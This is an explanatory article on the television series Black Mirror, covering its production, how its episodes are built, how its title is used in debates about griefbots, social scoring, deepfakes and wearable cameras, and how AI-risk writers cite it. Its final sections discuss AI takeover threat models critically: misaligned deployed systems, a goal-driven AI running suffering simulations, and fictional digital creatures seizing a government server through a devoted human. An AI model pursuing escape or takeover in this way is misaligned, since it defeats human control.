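# Black Mirror as a reference point in debates about AI and technology

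## The series and how its episodes are built

*Black Mirror* is a British television drama created by Charlie Brooker, who has produced it with Annabel Jones since 2011. It is an anthology series. Each episode has its own story, characters and setting, so viewers can start anywhere. Most episodes are speculative fiction that changes something about the world, usually by adding a technology, and follows the consequences. Many take place in a dystopia, an imagined society where life is bad in ways that comment on the present. Channel 4, a British public broadcaster, showed the first episodes in December 2011, and Netflix has released the new ones since October 2016. The series now has 33 episodes and one interactive film. People also use its title to describe real technology that unsettles them, including AI.

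Brooker came to *Black Mirror* from comedy and television criticism. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on the series traces his career from the satirical strip *TV Go Home*, through columns for the Guardian, to *Dead Set* (2008), in which zombies besiege the contestants of the reality show *Big Brother*.

Brooker explained the title in a Guardian essay of 1 December 2011, three days before the first broadcast. The black mirror is "the cold, shiny screen of a TV, a monitor, a smartphone", and he gave much the same account to The Music, an Australian magazine. He took the phrase from an Arcade Fire song. A switched-off screen is dark and reflects whoever is looking at it, which suits stories about what people do with their devices. He also wrote in the essay that the programme is about the way we might be living "in 10 minutes' time", a future close enough for viewers to recognise the kitchens and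 the office politics.

Brooker modelled *Black Mirror* on *The Twilight Zone*, the American anthology that Rod Serling created and that ran from 1959 to 1964. Serling wanted to write about racism and other subjects that made broadcasters nervous, so he used invented settings to avoid censorship. Brooker had less need to disguise his subjects, but he used the same method to write about technology, with a new cast and story in every episode. The production team considered adding a presenter or a linking theme but decided against both.

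Ribbonfarm's *Black Mirror as Hell-Is-Other-People Futurism* (2015), a blog essay, rejects the comparison between Serling and Brooker. It argues that Serling's what-ifs concern the nature of the world (what if the Earth were spiralling into the Sun?), while Brooker's concern human nature (what if all our relationships rest on lies?). This seems about half right. Serling wrote plenty about people. In "The Monsters Are Due on Maple Street" (1960), for example, a power cut is enough to turn neighbours against one another. But the essay does describe the emphasis of early *Black Mirror*, in which the machine usually works and the trouble starts with its owner.

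### From Channel 4 to Netflix

Brooker and Jones first pitched the idea to Channel 4's head of comedy as eight half-hour episodes by different writers, with a smaller role for technology than in the finished series. Channel 4 instead commissioned three hour-long episodes and paid for them out of its comedy budget. They were expensive because an anthology needs new sets and actors for each episode. The first to air was "The National Anthem", in which a kidnapper demands that the prime minister have sex with a pig on live television. Three more episodes followed in February 2013.

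Talks over a third series then stalled. Channel 4 asked for detailed synopses and, after a long wait, told the pair that their ideas "weren't very Black Mirror". They got only one feature-length special, "White Christmas", in December 2014. Netflix began streaming the existing episodes in the United States that month. It commissioned twelve new ones in September 2015, and in March 2016 it outbid Channel 4 for the British rights with an offer of $40 million. The twelve came out as two series of six, in October 2016 and December 2017. They are more varied than the earlier episodes. Brooker had looked back and noticed that every old episode trapped a character with no way out, so he tried a romance and a police procedural.

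*Bandersnatch*, released on 28 December 2018, is an interactive film about Stefan, a young programmer in 1984 who is turning a sprawling fantasy novel into a video game and starts to lose his sense of what is real. At intervals, the viewer chooses between two options on the screen to decide what Stefan does next. The film has more than a trillion possible routes and five distinct endings. Making it took so much work that the fifth series was delayed until June 2019 and had only three episodes. Netflix removed the film in May 2025 because supporting its interactive format was holding up other technical work.

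By the sixth series, in June 2023, Brooker wanted a reset. Many other dystopian dramas had appeared since 2011, and he did not want his own to become "the show about consciousness being uploaded into a little disc". He began with "Demon 79", a horror story with almost no technology, in which a demon urges a woman to kill three people. Another episode has a werewolf. The seventh series, six episodes released on 10 April 2025, partly returned to the show's original style. In Netflix Tudum's *Black Mirror Season 7 Is Now Streaming* (2025), Brooker called it "a little bit OG Black Mirror", though he also promised a mix of genres. It included the show's first sequel to an earlier episode, which continued the space story "USS Callister".

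The programme's future looked less certain for a few weeks that summer. Televisual, a British television trade magazine, found in company records that Brooker and Jones had resigned on 3 July 2025 as directors of Broke and Bones, the company that made it. They had founded the firm in 2020, and Netflix took a small stake, later exercised an option to buy the rest, and had exclusive rights to its projects. But both sides had said they wanted more *Black Mirror*, and in January 2026 Brooker confirmed an eighth series. Glassman (2026) reported in *Charlie Brooker Reveals Black Mirror Will Return*, written for Netflix's own magazine, that Brooker hoped it would be "more Black Mirror than ever".

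Filming began in Britain in the summer of 2026. *Black Mirror season 8 gets major production update* (Cormack, 2026) reports that some of it took place in Hope Cove, a village on the Devon coast, where the crew dressed a hotel and renamed it the Sandcastle. Brooker is writing and producing with Bisha K. Ali, his co-writer on "Demon 79", according to *‘Black Mirror’ Season 8 Has Officially Entered Production, Netflix Confirms* (Barna, 2026). Jones is still an executive producer, according to *Forog a Black Mirror 8. évada, ami minden eddiginél blackmirrorosabb lehet* (PCGURU, 2026), a report on a Hungarian games site. The series was still in production on 16 November, when *Black Mirror* (Adam, 2026), on the German site EndeNews, reported that it had no release date. Netflix is keeping the plots secret, so nobody outside the production can say whether the new episodes focus more on technology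 or the supernatural.

### How an episode is built

An episode usually starts in conversation. Brooker talks to Jones or someone else until a "what if" comes up, then considers whether some new technology could bring it about, so the predicament tends to come before the device. He also thinks about tone early. In ABC Audio's *Black Mirror renewed for season 8 at Netflix* (2026), he compares a series to an album and describes asking himself what the programme has not done yet and where the new episode would fit on the album. He avoids topical stories because the news may have moved on by the time an episode comes out.

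The second step is to keep the invention small. A typical episode has one impossible thing at a time, and everything around it stays familiar. In "Crocodile" (2017), it is the Recaller, a machine that shows a person's memories on a screen. An insurance investigator uses it for the ordinary task of settling accident claims. This restraint had a practical reason from the start, because the worlds in the original half-hour pitch were larger and more detailed, and Jones judged that nobody could do them properly in the running time.

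The device then magnifies a human weakness, which in "Arkangel" (2017) is a parent's fear. A mother who once lost her small daughter for a few frightening minutes agrees to an implant that lets her see whatever the girl sees. The implant works as the company promised, and years later the mother cannot stop using it. Brooker has consistently declined to blame the technology in such stories. "The villain is never technology", he said in a 2014 interview quoted in SlashFilm's *Why Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker Doesn't Think Technology Is A Problem*. He said that evil geniuses who want to enslave everyone bored him, but that he could relate to a man who gets obsessed with a gadget that gradually ruins his life.

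Then things keep getting worse. Brooker describes his premises as a "worst case scenario compounded", a habit he carried over from writing comedy, and says the ideas often make him laugh. "Crocodile" shows this most plainly, because each killing leads to the next. A woman who helped a friend hide a fatal hit-and-run kills him years later, when he wants to confess. That same night she sees a minor road accident from her hotel window. An investigator uses a memory machine to collect her memory of the accident and finds the murder too, so the woman kills the investigator and then the people who knew where the investigator was going. SlashFilm considers the machine a clear net positive for society, which is defensible because it exposes a murderer, but it also gives her a reason to kill every further witness.

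Brooker's writing process changed with the broadcaster. For Channel 4, he tried to put a cliffhanger before each advertisement break, often without knowing where the story would end. Later he wrote a full outline first, which ran from two to twenty-five pages. Many episodes reveal a fact about the situation only late on, so the viewer has to reinterpret what came before.

The recipe fits the whole run less well than its reputation suggests. *A cautionary tale of tech innovation*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls technology the programme's "main character" and presents each episode as a picture of how an existing technology could evolve. That description fits "Arkangel", but not the horror stories of 2023 or "The National Anthem", whose plot requires only things that already existed in 2011. Not every episode magnifies a weakness,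 either. In "Metalhead" (2017), a robot dog chases a woman, and no flaw of hers explains why it is after her.

### A worked example: "The Entire History of You"

The third episode, from December 2011, follows the recipe closely, although it is the only one Brooker has no writing credit for. Jesse Armstrong, then best known for the sitcom *Peep Show*, wrote it. He had been thinking about how fast computer memory was growing, and pitched a story about how much couples depend on being able to forget.

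The invention is the "grain", an implant the size of a grain of rice that sits behind the ear and records everything its owner sees and hears. The owner can use a small remote control to replay any moment, called a "re-do", privately in their eyes or on a screen for others to watch. They can also zoom in, change the speed, and run a lip-reading program on conversations that were out of earshot. Nearly everyone has a grain. Airport security staff look through passengers' recent memories, and parents check what the babysitter did by watching the baby's recording.

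Liam, a lawyer, leaves a job appraisal that he thinks went badly and replays it on the way to a dinner party. There he sees his wife, Ffion, laughing with a man called Jonas. He watches her face all evening, then spends the night replaying his recordings of it. When he questions her, she says that she and Jonas dated for a month, years ago. Liam plays back an old conversation in which she said it was a week. Under more questioning, she says it was six months. Drunk, he drives to Jonas's house, attacks him and makes him delete his recordings of Ffion. He crashes the car on the way home. Replaying his memory of the fight, he notices among Jonas's files a recording of Jonas and Ffion in Liam's own bed, from around the time she conceived their daughter. He makes her play her own memory of it in front of him. In the last scenes, he is alone in an empty house, replaying happier days, until he cuts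 the grain out with a razor blade.

Liam wants certainty from the device. It can give him a perfect record of what Ffion said and how she looked, but it can't show him whether she loves him, and every re-do leaves him with another detail to ask about. He turns out to be right about the affair, but his worst fear, that the child isn't his, is probably unfounded, since Brooker has said that Liam is the father.

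Some of the harm does come from the grain. Without it, the remark about a week would have been forgotten, and any argument over whether it was a week or a month would have been about who remembered correctly. The grain also lets one person demand proof from another. Once both know that a recording exists, Ffion can hardly refuse to show it, because refusing would look like a confession. Grains can be stolen, too. A thief cut one dinner guest's grain out from behind her ear, and a botched removal can blind the victim.

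The characters are responsible for the rest. Liam was jealous before any of this began, as Ffion points out when she reminds him of his earlier obsession with a man called Dan, and the drinking, the drive and the assault are his own choices. Armstrong thought the grain enabled a jealousy that was already there. Brooker called Liam weak, frightened and "a bit of a bully". Ffion and Jonas are responsible for the affair and the lies about it, which would have happened without implants.

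The grain matters more than some reviewers allowed when they concluded that a jealous man would find a way to wreck his marriage with or without it. Without it, Liam might well have driven Ffion away on suspicion, but she could have denied everything, and he could not have made her show him the recording of that night. A better complaint is that the story shows so little of what such a device would do to a society. The makers deliberately kept the story inside one household. They dropped wider consequences that Brooker had come up with, among them people who conduct their affairs in cinemas because copyright law requires grains to be off there.

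### How much of it concerns AI

Less than its place in arguments about AI would lead a newcomer to expect. Several episodes do turn on a digital copy, a software replica of a person's mind. They present these copies as conscious, so that a copy can suffer. "White Christmas" calls the device that holds one a "cookie". Sorting all 33 episodes by whatever mainly drives the plot gives roughly this:

| What drives the plot | Number | Episodes |
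|---|---|---|
| AI software or autonomous machines | 6 | "Be Right Back", "Hang the DJ", "Metalhead", "Joan Is Awful", "Hotel Reverie", "Plaything" |
| Digital copies of people | 6 | "White Christmas", "San Junipero", "USS Callister" and its sequel, "Black Museum", "Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too" |
| Social media, television and public spectacle | 7 | "The National Anthem", "Fifteen Million Merits", "White Bear", "The Waldo Moment", "Nosedive", "Hated in the Nation", "Smithereens" |
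| Recording and surveillance | 4 | "The Entire History of You", "Shut Up and Dance", "Arkangel", "Crocodile" |
| Virtual reality, implants and other inventions | 7 | "Playtest", "Men Against Fire", "Striking Vipers", "Beyond the Sea", "Common People", "Bête Noire", "Eulogy" |
| Crime or the supernatural, with technology incidental | 3 | "Loch Henry", "Mazey Day", "Demon 79" |

Another viewer could move three or four of these episodes to a different category. "Hated in the Nation" has robot bees as well as an online mob, and the man in "Eulogy" explores his old photographs with a software guide. Even on a generous count, AI and digital copies together account for well under half of the episodes. Machines that act against people without a human directing them are even rarer. "Metalhead" is the clear case, and "Plaything" is arguably another.

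## What people mean by "like a Black Mirror episode"

People now use the title almost as an adjective. Vocásek (2024), in *Who Is Awful?*, an article about how the series depicts AI and work, calls "a bit 'black mirror'" an already common phrase. It can be very loose. Gizmodo's *‘Black Mirror’ Will Bring More Dystopia to Our Dystopia With Season 8* (2026) likens the whole of 2026 to being trapped inside an episode, and names neither a device nor a plot. Nobody could check a comparison that broad. But someone who makes the Black Mirror comparison about a particular product or policy could be making any of four claims:

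1. The real device resembles the fictional one. To test this, compare what each of them does, who controls it and whether people can refuse it.
2. The series foresaw the device. The episode has to have come first, and to have been specific enough that it could have turned out wrong. The idea can't already have been in wide circulation, and the developers can't have taken it from the episode.
3. The device will lead to an outcome as bad as the one in the episode. This needs evidence about real users: how often the harm happens, and whether the device causes it. The plot is no help, because Brooker picks the worst case on purpose.
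4. Nobody should build it. Evidence of harm matters here too, but so do the benefits, the alternatives to a ban, and a moral judgement about which risks people may impose on others.

Someone who says a product is "like a Black Mirror episode" usually points out a resemblance and leaves the listener to infer what is wrong with the product. A product can closely resemble the one in an episode and still do its users good, or it can be wrong to build for a reason the episode never raises.

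Elon Musk once used the comparison to make a product sound exciting. On 28 August 2020, at an event for his brain-implant company Neuralink, someone asked whether users might eventually save and replay their memories. Musk said yes. According to Christian, in *Body Horror*, he added that this was "obviously sounding increasingly like a 'Black Mirror' episode", but that "they're pretty good at predicting". The Bangladeshi news agency BSS reported the same remark. The obvious match is "The Entire History of You", though Musk didn't mention that its hero ends up cutting the implant out with a razor blade. Memory replay was also still only a prediction of Musk's, so it couldn't confirm Brooker's. Neuralink was testing its device in pigs, and the researchers quoted by Morris (2020), in *Neurologists aren’t so sure about Elon Musk’s Neuralink brain implant startup*, disagreed about how much of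 an advance it was. Neuralink's first human patient, in 2024, used the implant to move a cursor.

### "Be Right Back" and griefbots

In "Be Right Back" (2013), Martha's boyfriend Ash dies in a car accident the day after they move to the country. A friend signs her up for a service that imitates dead people using their messages and social media posts. Martha is angry, but tries it after discovering that she is pregnant. At first she only types to the software. Then she uploads videos so that it can talk to her on the phone, and she starts to ignore her sister's calls. Later she activates an android that looks like Ash. It obeys her and has none of his faults. When she orders it out of the house one night, she is annoyed that it goes, because Ash would have argued. She takes it to a cliff and tells it to jump, but can't go through with it. Years later it lives in her attic, and her daughter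 visits it at weekends.

Griefbots, which are chatbots or avatars that imitate a dead person from their messages, voice or images, now exist, and some of their makers know "Be Right Back" well. Eugenia Kuyda, co-founder of the AI company Luka, built one from the chat logs of her friend Roman Mazurenko and released it in May 2016. She had watched the episode after Mazurenko's death, and wondered whether such a bot was a way of letting go or "just having a dead person in your attic". Most people responded well, but four of her friends found the bot disturbing, and one thought she had missed the lesson of the episode. Kuyda went on to found Replika, a companion chatbot that the episode partly influenced. Marius Ursache of the start-up Eterni.me called the fictional service a "creepier version" of his own plans, and said his company was trying to avoid helping mourners put off moving on.

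Larger companies have tried the idea too. In June 2022 Amazon demonstrated a planned feature that would let its voice assistant, Alexa, imitate anyone's voice from about a minute of audio, and had it read a child a story in a grandmother's voice. In November 2025 the actor Calum Worthy advertised 2wai, an app that turns a few minutes of video into a talking avatar. The advertisement showed an avatar of a dead woman chatting with her family, and many viewers compared it to *Black Mirror*.

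The resemblance is close for the half of the episode that takes place on a phone but poor for the android. Brooker made the same distinction, calling the synthetic body the "biggest leap" while he thought the rest "not that far-fetched".

Brooker deserves some credit for foresight, since the episode came before all of these products. But the idea was older than the episode. He had read about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose creator found his secretary deep in personal conversation with it within minutes. BINA48, a talking robot modelled on a living woman, had been on display since 2010. Replika is also less convincing as a successful prediction, because the episode helped inspire Kuyda to create it.

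Evidence on how real users fare is mixed. Studies of griefbots have found that people can use them to better understand their relationship with the dead person, though this depends on their personal, social and economic circumstances. That is a better outcome than Martha's, who ends up keeping the replica of her partner in the attic, but the studies don't rule out that some users would end up like her. The episode leaves out a scene Brooker had planned, and thinks the crew may have filmed, in which Martha runs out of credit and has to top up. The scene would have made the episode more useful as a warning, because a company that charges by the conversation has a reason to keep mourners talking.

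Some of the best objections to building griefbots depend little on the plot of "Be Right Back". Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, compared the Alexa feature to the episode, but he worried that the dead had not consented to the use of their voices, that nobody knew who owned the recordings, and that people would confuse the machine with the person. Others pointed out that fraudsters could use the same technology. Ash never agreed to be imitated either, though the episode spends little time on this. The lack of consent is a stronger objection than Martha's unhappiness because it applies even when the bot helps the person using it. It also supports requiring permission, which is much less restrictive than a ban.

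### "Nosedive" and China's social credit system

In "Nosedive" (2016), people rate each other from one to five stars after every encounter, and their average ratings determine how they live. Lacie has a 4.2 and wants a 4.5, which would get her a discount on an expensive flat. An old friend with a 4.8 asks her to give a speech at her wedding, where the highly rated guests could raise Lacie's score to 4.5. On the way there, small mishaps bring her down to 4.183. Her flight is cancelled, the only other flight requires a 4.2, and when she makes a scene, airport security deducts a full point from her score for a day. A lorry driver who gives her a lift says that her own late husband lost a place in cancer treatment because his score was too low. Lacie gatecrashes the wedding, insults the bride and ends up in a cell, where she cheerfully trades insults with the prisoner opposite.

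Many critics compared the episode to China's social credit system, a collection of national and local schemes that record the conduct of people and firms and reward or penalise it. The Chinese government does not give each citizen a score, though people who repeat the comparison often assume it does. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, reported in February 2022 that the system was fragmented, used little digital technology and dealt mainly with businesses. It wrote that the score "simply does not exist". Chinese officials have also distanced themselves from the idea. In July 2019 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, one of the agencies in charge, said that personal scores could carry incentives but "cannot be used for punishments".

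The belief in a national score has some basis in fact. Some cities experimented with points, which residents gained or lost for actions listed in public catalogues. In 2019 the central government told these cities that they could not punish anyone for a low score, and they either switched to rewards or dropped their plans. Foreign accounts have also frequently confused the government's system with Sesame Credit, a private score that an affiliate of the shopping company Alibaba introduced in 2015. It drew on customers' purchases, and people with good scores got easier loans and other perks. Customers could opt out.

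China's blacklists are the closest real equivalent to Lacie's trouble at the airport. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court started a list of people and companies that could obey a court order, usually to pay a debt, but refused to. It began with about 32,000 names, and anyone can view it online. People on the list can't buy plane tickets, but a court put them on it, and strangers' opinions of their manners play no part. Critics who attack an imaginary score miss the questions that the list does raise, such as whether the court got the facts right, how people get off the list, and whether public shaming is a fair way to collect a debt.

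The case that "Nosedive" showed foresight is weak. The Chinese government published its main plan for social credit in 2014, two years before the episode, and the American sitcom *Community* had an episode about a rating app that same year. Brooker's idea was older than the release date suggests, since he and Jones had pitched it as a film after the first series. But by the time they were preparing the episode, two entrepreneurs were promoting Peeple, an app for reviewing other people. Brooker saw the advertising and took it for a joke. Peeple resembles "Nosedive" far more than anything in China's social credit system does. After heavy criticism over harassment, its founders released only a weakened version in March 2016, seven months before the episode.

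### "Joan Is Awful" and the Hollywood strikes

"Joan Is Awful" was much better timed. Netflix released it on 15 June 2023, six weeks into a strike by Hollywood's writers and a month before its actors walked out too. Joan, a manager at a technology company, turns on the streaming service Streamberry, a parody of Netflix, and finds a drama about the day she has just had, with Salma Hayek playing her. A computer generates each instalment using data from Joan's devices, and it makes her look as unpleasant as possible because that keeps people watching. Joan's lawyer tells her that she agreed to it in the terms and conditions. Hayek can't stop the show either, because she licensed her likeness to the company. The two of them set out to destroy the computer, and there they learn that they are characters in a simulation of somebody else's life.

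Actors identified with Hayek's half of the story. One union member told the trade publication Deadline that they regarded the episode as "a documentary of the future". Their union, SAG-AFTRA, said the studios had proposed to scan background actors for a day's pay and reuse the scans. The studios denied wanting unlimited use. The dispute was over what a performer gives up by signing a contract, which is also Hayek's problem. Joan, by contrast, is a subscriber who never read the small print, and subscribers have no union to negotiate for them.

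The episode is probably the series' best claim to foresight about AI. The crew filmed it in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, had existed for years. Brooker had considered a story about news channels using them to fake politicians. He settled on television drama after watching *The Dropout*, a series about the collapse of the company Theranos, because its events seemed to have only just happened. His foresight was in working out who would want to misuse a tool that already existed.

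The episode is a weaker guide to how the dispute ended. Joan takes revenge by smashing the machine. The actors asked for "informed consent and fair compensation", which would allow scanning to continue, and their November 2023 agreement set rules on both. The writers had hoped to keep AI out of scriptwriting, but settled for terms that let a writer use it with the studio's permission and bar studios from requiring it. Brooker's view was closer to the settlement than to the episode's ending. He thought ChatGPT might be as useful to writers as Photoshop is to artists, and worried about what executives would do with it.

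Vocásek makes a related criticism of the strikers. He argues that slogans such as "AI has no soul" and "plagiarism machines" blame the technology and obscure the people who design it and decide how to use it. He calls this "sociotechnical blindness", a term from earlier research. He thinks the episode does better because it shows the company's staff and users as well as the AI. He is right about the episode, whose most important scene is arguably the one where Streamberry's chief executive explains her business plan to a journalist, but he is a little unfair to the strikers. Even if their slogans were about machines, they were picketing studios, and their demands were about what studios could do.

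### What commenters said about a wearable camera

Most people who make the comparison are ordinary members of the public. In *"Black Mirror?"*, Ma, Govers, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how social media users reacted to the Looki L1, a wearable camera that went on sale in August 2025. It films short clips whenever it detects a change in the wearer's surroundings or activity. AI then turns the clips into a summary of the day and an archive that the owner can search by asking questions. The camera is about the closest product on sale to the grain in "The Entire History of You".

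The researchers collected 5,053 comments (2,711 in English and 2,342 in Chinese) posted between August and December 2025 on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They left out posts from the company's own accounts. Software sorted the comments in each language into topics, and the researchers then read a sample from every topic and worked out the themes by hand.

In both languages, many commenters cited dystopian fiction, especially *Black Mirror* and George Orwell's *1984*. A typical comment was "Straight out of Black Mirror", and another person wrote that *1984* "wasn't supposed to be a product roadmap". The researchers concluded that these people were fitting the camera into a familiar story about technology going too far instead of engaging with its specific features. That seems a fair description of the comments, but it may underestimate the commenters, since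 someone who writes five words under a video could have every function of the grain in mind. The paper doesn't report how many comments were of this kind and covers only one product, so it can't show how common such comments are or whether other devices prompt them.

Many other commenters discussed specifics, asking about the battery, the subscription and where the company stored the data. Some thought the camera could help people with dementia. English speakers worried about hackers, while Chinese speakers worried more about employers and the state. One Chinese speaker imagined "an upgraded social credit system", so foreigners are not the only people who make that comparison.

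The English speakers who wanted the camera so they could win arguments will seem the oddest group to anyone who has seen "The Entire History of You". They called it "anti-gaslighting tech" and looked forward to proving what a partner or colleague had really said. Liam uses his grain for exactly this and loses his family as a result. The episode's plot would have been much more useful here than its title, because it gives a specific reason for doubt. A couple with perfect records may simply find more to fight about. But Liam's wife was lying to him, and some of these commenters may also be living with people who lie to them.

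### In the news and in politics

Journalists often use the comparison for atmosphere. Fortune (2023) wrote in June that speculation about AI replacing human workers "could have been lifted directly from a Black Mirror episode". It is hard to say which episode, since "Joan Is Awful" was still a week from release and the closest earlier one was perhaps "Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too" (2019), in which a pop star's aunt tries to replace her with a hologram. The fear of losing work to machines is far older than the series, and the reference adds only atmosphere.

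Campaigners use it the same way. Around the start of 2025, the British privacy group Big Brother Watch published a newspaper column, *Labour's Data Bill could open the floodgates to AI*, attacking the supermarket boss Richard Walker for dismissing privacy concerns about facial recognition in shops as out of touch with the "real world". The group said his real world was "like an episode of Black Mirror". It also made an argument that didn't depend on the comparison. Shoppers had told the group that similar scanners wrongly marked them as thieves, and that shops had then humiliated them in public and banned them.

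Clear examples from parliamentary debates on AI are harder to find. When the House of Lords discussed a bill to create an AI regulator in March 2024, the fiction that came up was *The Terminator*. The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, reported that peers heard how such films had shaped the "hopes and fears" of a generation of engineers. The remark concerned where attitudes to AI come from and gave no reason for or against any clause of the bill.

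The European Union's ban on social scoring may remind viewers of "Nosedive", but the resemblance is not evidence that the episode influenced the law. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) reported that the Parliament had kept the ban in its version of the AI Act, alongside bans on several kinds of biometric surveillance. Members adopted that version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023), the declared purpose was to encourage trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The ban has applied since February 2025.

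### The reputation for prediction

Brooker plays along with the idea that he can see the future. According to Gizmodo, he joked when announcing the eighth series that it was coming "just in time for reality to catch up with it".

The show's reputation for prediction is generous, because people notice the inventions that come to resemble something in the news and seldom mention the rest. There are 33 episodes, many with several inventions each. Several depend on digital copies of people, but nobody can make a conscious copy of anyone, and no insurer has a machine for reading witnesses' memories. Some of the successes were also less predictive than they seem, since rating apps and deepfakes already existed when Brooker wrote about them. His talent was for seeing what people would do with them once they were ordinary, which is harder than guessing that they would exist. The grain, an implant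 that records memories, is still fictional after fifteen years. The Looki L1, a wearable camera, films only short clips, and people online were asking how its battery could last so long.

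## How the series is used in AI-risk discussion and in teaching

Unlike most writing on AI risk, which is about harm that AI might do to people, the *Black Mirror* episodes about digital copies of people are mostly about how people might harm those copies.

In "White Christmas" (2014), a woman called Greta buys a copy of herself to run her home. The copy thinks she is the real Greta until Matt, whose job is training such copies, explains that she is software inside an egg-shaped device. She refuses to be a servant, so Matt makes a few seconds feel to her like six months with nothing to do, and she gives in. It later turns out that Matt has been talking all along to a copy of a murder suspect called Joe to get a confession, which the police use against the real Joe. An officer then makes Joe's copy experience 1,000 years a minute, with a Christmas song playing on repeat.

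The villain of "USS Callister" (2017) is Robert Daly, a programmer who feels slighted at the games company he co-founded. He copies his colleagues using DNA from things like a used coffee cup, and puts the copies in a private version of the company's game, where he is captain of a starship. When the copy of Nanette, a new employee, won't obey him, he removes her face so that she can't breathe. He once killed a copy of a colleague's young son in front of the father's copy. The crew can't escape by dying, because Daly keeps the DNA and can make them again. In the 2025 sequel, his business partner turns out to have done much the same to Daly, keeping a copy of him alone inside the game to build planets for it.

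### The moral argument and its weak points

Both stories rest on the same argument. If a digital copy is conscious, its suffering matters. Because people can duplicate software and speed it up, one owner could cause suffering on a very large scale at home, without anyone else knowing.

Few people would reject the opening claim, because it is conditional. They disagree about whether a digital copy could be conscious. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. By the same reasoning, a simulated brain might produce all of Greta's protests without anyone there to suffer. "White Christmas" doesn't help settle this, because Brooker shows what the copy sees and feels, which assumes that the copy is conscious. *Mind Crimes*, an essay about the episode on a design blog, compares the excuse that a copy is "just code" to excusing human suffering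 because people are "just atoms". That is a good reply to Matt, who knows that his threats work because the copy dreads them, but it wouldn't persuade Searle, who thought that brains produce consciousness in a way that programs can't.

Other philosophers, such as David Chalmers, take the possibility more seriously. In a 2019 interview excerpted in *Beyond human minds*, a podcast compilation from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Chalmers said he expected conscious AI to arrive well before human-level AI. He was open to the idea that it already existed, perhaps at the level of a worm, though he thought the consensus was against this.

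Duplication can also make it unclear how many victims there are. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the ethics of such minds, explains that anyone with spare hardware could copy them exactly, so their numbers might grow exponentially until some other resource ran short. If an owner ran the same Greta on a thousand machines with identical inputs, it isn't obvious that there would be a thousand victims rather than one whose experience has a thousand physical causes. 80,000 Hours's agenda for an interview with the philosopher Jeff Sebo included whether copies are one person or many and whether the original owns the copy. The doubt about numbers has limited force, though, because copies who work in different houses see different things, and their experiences soon diverge.

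One could object that Joe's thousand years last only a minute by the clock. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Andreas Mogensen asks whether what matters is how long a pain lasts by the clock or how long it feels. He observes that the badness of pain seems especially likely to depend on felt duration, since people naturally think pain is bad because of how it feels. If so, the officer's setting is as cruel as it looks. The price of computing power would still limit how much suffering an owner could cause, whatever the speed. To fit a thousand years into a minute, a computer has to run the copy more than 500 million times faster than life, and it does about as much work in total as it would over a millennium.

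Most people don't share Daly's motive, which is sadism. The laziness of Greta's owner is more common, but a company that wants to automate a kitchen has little reason to use a resentful copy of a human when ordinary software will do.

### Who cites the episodes

The clearest use of an episode by someone working on AI risk is Max Daniel's talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, which deals with the question of motive at length. S-risks are risks of severe involuntary suffering on a cosmic scale, exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Speaking to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, Daniel opened with Greta's story. He said her exact fate was "quite unlikely", then asked them to imagine it lasting the rest of her life and happening to a huge population of such copies across the universe.

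Daniel agreed that deliberate cruelty on that scale was implausible, but described other ways that suffering on that scale could happen. People might create software that can suffer but can't tell anyone. A powerful AI with some unrelated goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might run simulations to help it reach that goal, and those simulations could suffer. Or rival agents might do terrible things to beat each other, as countries do in wars that neither side enjoys. He concluded that s-risks were at least not much less likely than extinction from superintelligent AI.

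This conclusion is hard to support. The paperclip scenario requires everything an AI takeover requires, plus software that can suffer and a reason to run it, so it is less likely than the takeover unless those extra conditions are certain to hold. Accidental suffering doesn't require a takeover, which helps Daniel's case, but it does require conscious software. He was more careful about priorities, rejecting the argument that people should work on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks. It also matters how likely they are, how easy they are to reduce and how many people already work on them.

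Greta is an odd example of suffering by accident, because she can complain in English. In 80,000 Hours' *Robert Long on why large language models like GPT (probably) aren't conscious*, Long, a philosopher, gives a more useful example. He describes a robot that registers damage to its body, and worries that its makers might "stumble into" causing enormous suffering. Other examples of AI-risk writers building an argument on an episode are hard to find, perhaps because a philosopher can invent a case that fits the point exactly.

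### What the series shows of losing control

In "USS Callister" the viewer wants the copies to escape, and they do. Anyone worried about loss of control, meaning AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people can't stop, would be more nervous about letting software out. *Robert Long on how we're not ready for AI consciousness*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025, describes how people might exploit conscious beings if they are too dismissive, or rush to "liberate" AI systems and make them harder to control if they are too sympathetic.

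"Plaything" (2025) is about someone who is too sympathetic to digital creatures. In the 1990s Cameron, a games journalist, steals a copy of a game whose cute creatures, the Thronglets, are supposedly conscious. Their creator has a breakdown and wipes the code from his company's computers, but the stolen copy survives. Cameron, who believes he can understand the creatures when he takes LSD, kills a man for torturing them. He spends the next forty years giving them more hardware. Finally he gets himself arrested, draws a piece of code, and holds it up to a police security camera, which lets the Thronglets take over the government's central server. They broadcast a signal, and everyone in the city collapses.

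Much of this resembles what AI-risk writers worry about. Deleting the original doesn't help once somebody has a copy, the software gains computing power gradually, and a devoted human does what it can't do itself. But arguments about loss of control usually begin with developers who give a system a goal that doesn't quite match what they want, fail to notice, and deploy it, perhaps because a competitor is about to. The episode skips this part, which most needs explaining. The Thronglets come from one eccentric programmer, and the takeover depends on a magic drawing. It isn't even clear that they mean harm. Cameron says that they will merge with humanity and end conflict, and the episode finishes before showing whether he is right.

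"Metalhead" (2017) explains still less. After an unexplained collapse of society, Bella and two companions break into a warehouse. A robot "dog" kills the other two and hunts her across the countryside. She drains its battery by throwing sweets at it from a tree, and later destroys it with a shotgun, but it has already sprayed her with trackers and more dogs are coming. The episode convincingly portrays a machine that is relentless without hating anyone. The director imagined that someone had deployed the dogs in a war. If so, they are probably working as designed, and the trouble is that nobody is left to switch them off. That makes the episode more relevant to autonomous weapons than to AI that develops the wrong goals. Brooker's first script was about neither, because in it a man operated the dog from home and left the controls to give his children a bath.

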